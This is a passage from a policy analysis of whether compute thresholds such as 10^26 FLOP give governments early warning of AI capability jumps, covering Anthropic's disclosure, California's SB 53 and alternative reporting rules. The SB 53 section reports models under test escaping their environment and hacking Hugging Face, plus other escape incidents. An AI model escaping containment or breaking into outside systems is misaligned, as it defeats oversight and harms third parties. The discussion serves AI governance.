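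According to IT之家, McCandlish concluded that compute is a less accurate guide to the pace of progress than people had expected, because much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. He also concluded that progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. He still considers compute essential to AI research, but he objects to rules based only on the size of a single run.

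The disclosure contradicts at least some careful outside estimates. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts believed only a few models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major developers would probably cross the line soon. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 17 new models above the line in 2026. Anthropic has now stated that most of its 2026 releases were below it. Other companies may have trained larger models, so the forecast could still be right, but a 10^26 rule has probably produced less information about Anthropic than its supporters would have expected.

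Nesov's estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models shows how such errors arise. He worked backwards from what it should cost Anthropic to run the model, and arrived at 650 billion active parameters. He then assumed that Anthropic had used 120 training tokens for each of them, or 78 trillion in total:

6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

After the disclosure, Nesov revised both assumptions, to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

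6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) = 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Outsiders cannot observe either number directly. Changing them by plausible amounts moved the model from three times the American threshold to below it.

Nesov has halved his estimate of the hardware used for the run, from about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 25,000, while his estimate of the number of operations has fallen by a factor of four. He had assumed that Anthropic used a compact 8-bit number format, but now considers a 16-bit format more likely. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second in the 8-bit format. Under a rule that counts operations without regard to format, two companies that use the same chips for the same length of time could therefore report figures that differ by a factor of two.

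#### What the statement leaves open

Anthropic gave no figures for individual models. "Most" allows for several exceptions, and Nesov thinks Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 are among them. The statement also covers only models Anthropic released in 2026, so it excludes the unreleased model from November that scored well above Fable 5.2 on the company's index.

McCandlish also did not name the models that advanced the frontier. Fable 5 was the only Claude model to set an overall record on Epoch AI's index between February and July 2026. Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and scored about a point less. Either Fable 5 took less than 10^26 FLOP, contrary to Nesov's guess, or McCandlish was referring to a narrower frontier, such as coding, or to a later release, such as Opus 5.5.

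It is also unclear how Anthropic counts training compute when one model learns from another. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the model underlying Mythos. If Anthropic counts only the compute used to train Opus 4.8 itself, Opus 4.8 could be below the threshold even if a much larger training run contributed to it.

Anthropic has some interest in being seen as the most efficient developer, which McCandlish believes it is. But he acknowledges that the disclosure helps competitors, and he expects the lower threshold Anthropic has proposed to affect Anthropic more than most other companies. These are reasons to take the statement seriously, though they do not make up for the missing figures.

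#### What it means for a 10^26 rule

The disclosure weakens the case for using the 10^26 threshold to select models for testing more than the case for using it as an early warning. Opus 5 scored 161.6, less than a point below the record, and Nesov thinks it may have taken less than 10^26 FLOP. If so, the threshold missed one of the strongest models in the world, although Heim and Koessler meant it to select such models for testing. But none of the Opus or Sonnet models with an Epoch AI score rose above the trend line, so officials who received no notice of them did not miss a jump on this scale.

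Nesov also argues that developing the most dangerous abilities might still take a training run large enough to be reported. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and Anthropic's later methods are three times as efficient, reproducing it would take 10^26 FLOP, right at the reporting threshold, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. Nesov expects the model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is also a guess and a quarter of his earlier estimate.

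Fable 5.2 is a borderline case. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, it scored 174 on the ECI, almost exactly what it needed to count as a jump. That was about 11.5 points above Fable 5's score five months earlier, while the trend predicted a rise of about 6.

Nesov guesses that Anthropic made Fable 5.2 by continuing to train Fable 5, without a new pretraining run. If so, any notice would have come when Anthropic began the original run, many months before the improvement, and under a rule that requires one notice per model, the company might not have had to give another. Premise 4, that the notice comes before the capability exists, would have been technically true, but the notice would not have been a useful warning of this improvement.

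### The Hugging Face incident and SB 53

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the incident did not trigger California's law. There are three possible reasons, and each calls for a different fix.

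According to IT之家, McCandlish argues that the incident fell outside the rules because they rely on the 10^26 threshold. This is possible. OpenAI itself is almost certainly covered, since one earlier training run above the threshold is enough to cover a company, and GPT-4.5 was probably such a run. But the duty to report critical safety incidents concerns frontier models, meaning models that themselves took more than 10^26 operations to train. If the two models under test took less, the duty did not apply to them. McCandlish's explanation is an inference, because OpenAI has not published the models' compute and he concedes that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data.

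State officials said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). They were probably referring to the severity of the harm rather than to compute. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

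The law sets a high bar for catastrophic risk, which the California State Assembly's analysis describes as risk that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The July incident closely matches the kinds of conduct the law lists, which include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains. But nobody has reported harm on that scale from the break-in. The law would therefore probably not have required a report even if both models had been trained with 10^27 FLOP, except perhaps under the fourth category, where lawyers could argue about whether the models had deceived OpenAI and how much they had raised the risk.

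The public had no documents about the models because the models were unreleased, and SB 53 requires those documents only on release. This does not by itself explain the missing incident report, because the law's list of incidents is not limited to models on sale.

OpenAI nevertheless considers the stage of development part of the problem. In August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Under its proposed new definition, which Constantin quotes, an incident would include conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information, even if no one was hurt. The proposal would leave the compute threshold unchanged.

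California published its own account, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. The governor's announcement of the report, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It lists recommendations including wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. None of the listed recommendations mentions a different compute threshold. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53's first year, also concludes that California must ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents.

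State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. The first annual report on whether to change SB 53's compute threshold is not due until 2027, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

The definition of an incident is the best-supported explanation, because it would have excluded the break-in however much compute the models used. The timing of the damage matters more for early warning. It happened during testing, so a notice at the end of training or shortly before release would have come too late for Hugging Face. A notice at the start of training might have come in time, but it would not have indicated that the models could break out.

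### Hits, misses and false alarms

In the count below, o1 qualifies as a jump because of its ECI score, Mythos Preview qualifies because of its hacking ability, and Fable 5.2 is a borderline case. The other models with known scores did not exceed the trend by enough to count.

| | Threshold of 10^25 | Threshold of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 2 probable (o1, Mythos Preview) | None confirmed; 1 possible (Mythos Preview) |
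| Misses | None known | 1 probable (o1); 1 possible (Mythos Preview) |
| Borderline jump | Probably reported (Fable 5.2) | Unknown (Fable 5.2) |
| False alarms | GPT-4.5 and probably GPT-5, Fable 5 and most of the Opus models | GPT-4.5 probably; GPT-5 and Fable 5 possibly |
| Correct silence | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 and probably Opus 4.6 to 4.8 |

The lower threshold looks better at catching jumps mainly because it would have produced a notice about almost every leading model. The table also leaves out most of the industry. None of the models that set records between GPT-5 and Fable 5 was a jump, so any notices about new models from Google, xAI or Meta in that period would have added to the false alarms on the general scale.

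Mythos Preview's training compute is undisclosed, so the 10^26 FLOP rule caught either one of the two jumps or neither, depending on whether the model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. If Fable 5.2 is included, the rule caught between zero and two of the three jumps.

Even complete disclosure would leave a very small sample. A rule that caught only half of all jumps in the long run would still catch two out of two a quarter of the time, so the apparently perfect record of the 10^25 threshold is weak evidence. The cases are also chosen unevenly, because people study o1 and Mythos Preview for being surprising and GPT-4.5 for being disappointing, but pay little attention to ordinary models that would have triggered ordinary notices. The two jumps were also measured on different scales, and if only the general index counted, Mythos Preview might be another false alarm rather than a jump.

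## Other thresholds and other things developers could report

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably have given governments notice of both o1 and Claude Mythos Preview, while a threshold of 10^26 would have covered Mythos Preview at most. The simplest change is therefore to lower the threshold. Legislators could also let the threshold change over time, base the duty to report on the company instead of the training run, or ask for information more closely related to capability than FLOP.

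### A lower threshold for large developers

Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations from June written mainly for the American federal government. The framework would cover companies that develop models taking more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that dangerous models may come to need less compute, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make sense.

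The framework would require companies to test their models for risks in four areas (biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research), publish a risk report at least every six months, and publish test results when they release a significantly more capable model to the public. The 10^25 figure only determines which companies have these duties. Companies would not have to report that they have started a training run, so a legislator who wanted early warning would have to add that requirement.

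Such a notice would still cause many false alarms. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the size condition removed half of them, at least one notice would still arrive in about 98% of quarters. Assuming, as before, 0.8 jumps a year, only about one notice in 20 would precede a jump. The condition would not have removed any hits among the known cases, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both far above it.

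David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that the threshold is too far below the frontier. On 17 October, he wrote that a draft bill from Anthropic "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he put the threshold about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and argued that large companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than their smaller rivals.

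The factor of 100 may be right for the very largest runs, but it is too high for many leading models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, so they were less than ten times above the proposed threshold. Sacks's point about cost is stronger. At the price DeepSeek gives for pretraining V3, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $16 million, which many start-ups can afford. A law with only the compute threshold would cover start-ups that trained at this scale.

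The obvious reply is that the law also has a size condition. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that the two conditions together capture only a small number of companies. A start-up that spends $16 million on a training run would be exempt unless it also had $500 million in AI revenue or a billion-dollar research budget. But the law could still cover companies that are not at the frontier. Cursor's Composer 2.5 probably took at least 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, counting its base model, so the law would cover Cursor once it earned enough. More software companies will meet both conditions as AI revenue grows and computing gets cheaper, which gives some support to the "eventually" in Sacks's post.

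Sacks was criticising the draft bill, so the reply answers him only if the bill contains the size condition. Anthropic's public statements suggest that it does. A spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that the draft translates the framework into legislative language, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). But Cimino also said that the draft leaves out some of what Anthropic wants and that the company will revise parts of it. Neither statement mentions the size condition, so only the bill's definition of a covered developer can settle the question.

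The draft may also be harder to update than the framework suggests. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If the 10^25 figure were equally fixed, the gap between it and the largest training runs would grow about fivefold a year.

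According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a US House discussion draft from June 2026 keeps the 10^26 threshold for models but adds a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers, which state laws don't have. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* gives that threshold as $50 million in the previous year, or $500 million for a "large" developer. The draft would exempt more models than Anthropic's proposal but fewer companies of moderate size.

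### Thresholds that move

A threshold could rise automatically with the largest known training run. Setting it at a tenth of that run's compute would keep the number of notices roughly stable, at about 15 a year, but one very large run could exempt everyone else. Suppose the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If a company trains a model with 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 1.5 × 10^26. A rival that uses better methods to build an equally capable model with 10^26 FLOP would no longer have to report it. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would also fall below the new threshold.

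Regulators would also have to know the size of the largest run. Developers usually keep this secret, so a government would have to rely on outside estimates or on the reports it received, which might not cover foreign companies. Nesov's estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models fell by a factor of four after Anthropic's disclosure, and a threshold based on that estimate would have fallen by the same factor.

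To reduce false alarms, a government could ask for notice only of runs well above the trend. The Llama results suggest that a run must use at least 2.5 times the compute the trend implies to produce a jump through size alone. If the trend starts at GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP and grows fivefold a year, it reaches about 4.6 × 10^26 by the release of GPT-4.5, which used an estimated 2 × 10^26, and 2.8 × 10^27 by the release of Mythos Preview, which used an estimated 10^27. Neither model would have triggered a notice, and o1 would not have either. The rule would have avoided the false alarm about GPT-4.5 but missed both of the period's jumps.

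Another option is to compare each run with the developer's own largest previous run. A rule that required notice of any run at least three times larger might have caught Mythos Preview, if Greenblatt's guess of 10^27 FLOP is right and Anthropic's earlier models took less than 10^26. It would have given a false alarm for GPT-4.5 and missed o1. Possibly catching one of two jumps is weak support, especially for a rule designed with these cases in view. But the rule does have the advantage of comparing models within a family, where the relationship between compute and capability is most regular.

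California's legislature tried to adjust for the falling price of compute. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, explains that SB 1047 originally used only the 10^26 FLOP figure. Later versions added a condition that the training run cost more than $100 million. At DeepSeek's price, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $160 million, so the cost condition would make no difference. If the price halved, $100 million would buy about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the cost condition would become the effective threshold. This protects small companies as compute gets cheaper, but it doesn't help detect models that become capable through better algorithms, and it raises the compute threshold just as such models need less compute.

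### Duties based on the company

A government could drop the condition about training runs and require regular reports from every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The company would have to report on reinforcement learning, experiments and models it uses internally, even if no single run is unusually large.

OpenAI's research spending was rising while it developed GPT-5, even though the final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. A reporting duty based on research spending would therefore have applied throughout, including during the work on o1. It would probably have missed a smaller company like DeepSeek, but R1 was slightly behind o1, so this would not have meant missing a jump on the general capability scale.

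OpenAI would meet the condition every quarter, whether or not it was about to produce a jump in capability, so coverage alone would not warn officials of one. They would learn something only from the reports, which is why the trigger has to come with a useful reporting duty.

A spending threshold could also be slow to cover new companies. Suppose a company raises $2 billion in January and starts a very large training run in March. If the threshold is based on the previous year's accounts, the company has no duties until the following January, by which time it may have released the model. A compute notice would reveal the run in March. Legislators could close part of this gap by counting planned spending, but that is harder to verify.

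Accounts are fairly easy to check because auditors already examine them for other purposes. Most disputes would be about definitions. For example, a company that sells office software with an AI assistant must decide how much of the subscription price is AI revenue. The House draft avoids this problem by using the gross revenue of a company and its affiliates, but it would also cover a small AI laboratory that belongs to a large retailer. Research spending is better than revenue for early warning, because a company can spend billions on a model before it has any customers.

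### The defence of compute and the problem of scattered training

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from late 2024, argues that the alternatives to compute thresholds are worse. It mainly discusses which models companies should have to test for dangerous abilities. Testing all of them would mean thousands of expensive evaluations, mostly of models that could not plausibly be dangerous, and would hurt start-ups, so regulators need some way to choose. Transformer considers the number of users, a model's "demonstrated impact" and the money spent on it, and argues that all of these correlate less with performance than training compute does. Many of them are also known only after release, too late to catch a danger beforehand.

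The point about timing is convincing for users and impact, but it does not apply to a company's research budget, which exists before the model does. Transformer gives no figures for the correlations, and spending on a training run should track compute closely at any given time because most of the money buys compute. Transformer itself uses this link between spending and compute to argue that a compute threshold only affects companies that can afford the tests.

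Transformer suggested a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below the amount expected for GPT-5. If tests of that generation revealed nothing dangerous, regulators would raise the threshold for the next. This relied on frontier models arriving in waves of similar size. GPT-5 used much less compute than the earlier pattern implied, so a threshold just below the expected figure could have missed it. Transformer foresaw the difficulty with models like o1 and proposed counting reinforcement learning or inference compute as well, or covering any model as capable as those above the threshold. It conceded that the last idea was "a bit of a fudge". Regulators could apply that idea only after someone had tested the model.

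Ball questions instead whether governments could detect large runs at all. Developers have good reasons to spread one training run over several data centres. They can more easily find five sites with two gigawatts of power each than one with ten, universities could pool their chips, and Chinese companies need to make the most of a limited supply of chips. Spreading a run also makes its full size harder for governments to see.

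Splitting a training run across data centres weakens the checks on a dishonest developer, although an honest one must still report the same total, because the thresholds count all the operations wherever they take place. Executive Order 14110's reporting rule for large computing clusters, for example, applied to each data centre separately. Ten data centres, each with a fifth of the reportable capacity, would all have been exempt, but together they could have performed 10^26 operations in under six days at their theoretical maximum speed. Ball points out that rules requiring cloud companies to identify customers with large training runs have the same weakness, since a customer could split a run among several companies and keep each share too small to trigger the rule.

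Transformer replies that a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. Ball largely agrees about the leading companies and worries more about other actors. He also acknowledges that training across multiple sites faces technical obstacles. The sites must constantly exchange parameter updates, and the speed of light limits how quickly they can do so. In 2024 it was also unclear whether such training would work across different owners' data centres or different types of chip.

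The reply is much stronger for a threshold of 10^26 than for one of 10^25. At DeepSeek's price per chip-hour, a secret run just above the lower threshold would need about 8 million chip-hours and cost $16 million. A company could do it in 100 days by using five data centres with fewer than 700 chips at each. Under Anthropic's size condition, most companies that might try this would have no reason to hide the run, but only because they would be exempt from reporting it.

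### Reports on how companies use their compute

Companies could report all their computing instead of individual training runs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose this disclosure to verify that companies are slowing down AI development. It could also help a government that only wants early warning of capability jumps.

Each company would keep a database of everything its chips do. Each entry would record the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the user and the time. It would also include details that depend on the work, such as the code and datasets for research, or the number of tokens for a model in use and whether its outputs are used to train another model. The company would convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, and sort the work into categories with the help of AI and human reviewers. It would also estimate how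 many chips stood idle.

The company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In Dean and Larsen's example, the shares are as follows:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research to improve capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers, with outputs not used for training | 19% |
| Serving customers, with outputs used for training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
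| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The first category includes experiments, data generation, training runs and the internal use of models for any of these, so it covers most of the work that a notice about a single training run leaves out.

The share of compute used for research can mislead officials who don't also know the total. If a company doubles its number of chips and reduces research from 64% to 50% of their use, its research compute still rises by 56%, but officials who see only the percentages would conclude that the company had slowed down. The underlying database contains the chip-hours, so a government could require companies to report those as well.

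Even the totals would not reveal a coming jump. Suppose a company has 500,000 chips as fast as DeepSeek's, uses 64% of them for capabilities research and runs them as efficiently as DeepSeek did in pretraining. It would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP of research every two weeks. The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3-Base into R1-Zero took at most about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.05% of that. A similar breakthrough would be too small to notice in the total. The total would also hide a large shift between pretraining and reinforcement learning, because both are in the same category. A finer breakdown would reveal that shift, but not small, important experiments.

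The frequency of false alarms is hard to estimate because no company has published a series of these reports. Research compute would rise whenever a new data centre opened, and its share of total compute would rise whenever customers used the product less. But with fortnightly reports, officials could learn within a year or so how much the figures normally vary, which they could not learn from a handful of notices.

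Auditors would have a lot of evidence but would face difficult judgements. Dean and Larsen concede that they cannot define capabilities research precisely. They would have companies describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside that category, so that readers could judge whether the company had classified them properly. They worry about executives deceiving the auditor, about staff hiding work from executives, and about companies using outside chips that the database does not cover, a problem that scattered training also creates for compute notices.

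### Test results during training

Officials worried about a jump in hacking ability would learn more from a hacking test than from information about chips. Developers regularly save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and can test each one. A rule could require them to report test results at fixed points in a training run, along with the scores they expect from the finished model.

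Testing R1-Zero every 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, about ten times in all, would have revealed its large gains in mathematics during training, even though this stage used very little compute. But the reinforcement learning took about 101,000 chip-hours, or a little over eight days on 500 chips, so a report from the halfway point would have come only about four days before the end. Pretraining lasts longer, but a pretrained checkpoint may do badly on a test that the same model passes after reinforcement learning.

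Frequent testing also increases the number of false alarms. If random variation in scores puts a model above the threshold for a jump 5% of the time, ten independent tests would produce at least one false alarm in about 40% of training runs. Successive checkpoints resemble one another, so the true rate would be lower. Officials could reduce the rate further by asking for a second test before acting on a surprising result.

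Under most current proposals, developers would report results later than this. Anthropic's six-monthly risk reports would include models the company serves to others and any substantially riskier ones it uses only internally, but six months is a long time at the present pace of progress. If Anthropic had published a report in early February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6, the next would not have been due until August, four months after Mythos Preview came out. The framework's requirement to publish test results on release would not necessarily have helped either, because it applies to models for general access and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Anthropic accepts that reports may need to become more frequent if progress accelerates.

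The leaked draft bill would add a faster reporting route. According to TechSpot, an evaluator who found that a model posed a catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The speed of a warning would then depend more on how often models were assessed than on how quickly evaluators reported. The Secure AI Act, proposed in the Senate, would give the National Security Agency at least 21 days' access to frontier models, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Three weeks is enough time to test a finished model and warn the most exposed companies, but not to rebuild a hospital's computer systems.

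The quality of the results depends on who does the testing. Hashim criticises the draft bill for letting evaluators certify themselves, and quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that these evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly finds that OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation largely fail to specify how measurements would be made, how thresholds would be defined and which institutions would assess models.

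Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, propose that the government build its own capacity to measure models. They suggest using a general scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, keeping some tests private so that companies cannot train for them, and giving outside evaluators access to internal models. Companies would also have to devote minimum shares of their compute to serving customers and to safety research, and the government would adjust those minimums based on how capable the models turn out to be. The plan regulates compute and uses measurements of capability to check whether the regulation works. A warning system could do something similar, with officials using compute figures to decide when to test and test results to decide what to prepare for.

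A legal threshold based on a model's capabilities is harder to apply before training. Ball notes that the Commerce Department's proposed rule for cloud companies referred to models with "potential capabilities" for malicious hacking, and asks how a cloud company, or even the developer, could know these in advance. A rule can avoid this problem by using the company's size or planned compute to decide who must test, and using the test results only to decide what happens next.

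### Reports on how much AI speeds up research

Companies could also report how much AI is speeding up their research, a danger that none of the compute thresholds cover. Anthropic's framework lists automated research as one of its four risks, so Anthropic's risk reports would have to discuss this.

Such a report would warn of a change in the general pace of progress rather than of a single model. Suppose the pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index doubles from 14 to 28 points a year. At 14 extra points a year, models would take about five months to get 6 points above the old trend, which is roughly the distance that counts as a jump. Officials who heard about the change immediately would have most of that time to prepare, but they might hear much later. METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic to October 2025 but did not begin its investigation until August 2026.

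The speed-up is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe how fast the same company would have progressed without AI. A company could instead report simpler facts, such as the share of research compute used by jobs that AI agents started. An auditor could calculate this share from the database in Dean and Larsen's proposal, which would record which agents started which research jobs. The share could rise from 20% to 80% without research becoming four times as fast, since agents may run many experiments of little value. Such a rise would still give officials a reason to ask for a fuller investigation like METR's.

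Lifland and colleagues suggest lengthening the warning by barring companies from using a model for AI research until some months, perhaps nine, after it finishes training. Outside evaluators would then have time to study the model before it helped build its successor. Auditors would have to distinguish AI research from other internal work, the same classification problem that Dean and Larsen face.

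### What a compute notice would add

A government that received all these reports would rarely need a FLOP figure to estimate capability, because test results would be better evidence. Pretraining loss would be too, if officials could compare it with the losses of the company's earlier models. The compute notice would still be useful for three narrower purposes.

Notification of a training run can arrive before there is anything to test. If a company tells the government in January about a run planned for April, officials can use that date to arrange security checks and schedule tests of the first checkpoints. An allocation report, by contrast, might not reveal the run even after it has started. In the example of the company with 500,000 chips, a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days would take only about a fifth of its research compute.

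A notice can also reveal a developer that is exempt from the other duties. At DeepSeek's price, a new company with no revenue could train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP for about $320 million, well below Anthropic's condition of $1 billion in research spending. Fuller reports every fortnight might be an unreasonable burden for such a company, but an email about one very large run would not be. To reveal these developers, the notice requirement should apply to companies of any size and have a high compute threshold.

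Finally, auditors can compare the notice with the company's other records. A declared run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP should correspond to about 160 million chip-hours at DeepSeek's efficiency. If the database lists only half that many hours, the company may have used outside chips, counted operations differently or made a mistake. A wider counting rule, or a combined measure of training and inference, would make this comparison harder because more of the work would be spread across the database.

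The ratings below are judgements based on the few known jumps and on how each rule would work. The ratings for the last three rows assume that large developers must report and that officials receive the results promptly.

| Rule or report | Hit rate | False alarms | Lead time | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at 10^25 FLOP, large developers only | High in known cases | Very many | Weeks to months | Fairly easy |
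| Notice at a tenth of the largest run | Uncertain; misses efficient models after one very large run | Many | Weeks to months | Harder; requires knowing the largest run |
| Notice at 2.5 times the trend | Zero out of two known jumps | Few | Weeks to months | Harder; requires an agreed trend |
| Notice at three times the developer's own record | At most one out of two | Some | Weeks to months | Fairly easy once past runs are on file |
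| Duties based on research spending or revenue | High coverage, but no warning of a particular jump | Constant if treated as a warning | Long for established companies, short for newcomers | Easy, apart from defining AI spending and revenue |
| Compute-allocation reports | Low for jumps from small experiments; otherwise untested | Unknown | Possibly months | Difficult; requires access to internal records |
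| Test results during training | High for abilities that the tests cover | Few if surprising results are repeated | Days to weeks | Moderate; requires independent testers |
| Reports on research speed | Good for a change of pace, poor for a single jump | Probably many | Up to several months | Very difficult |
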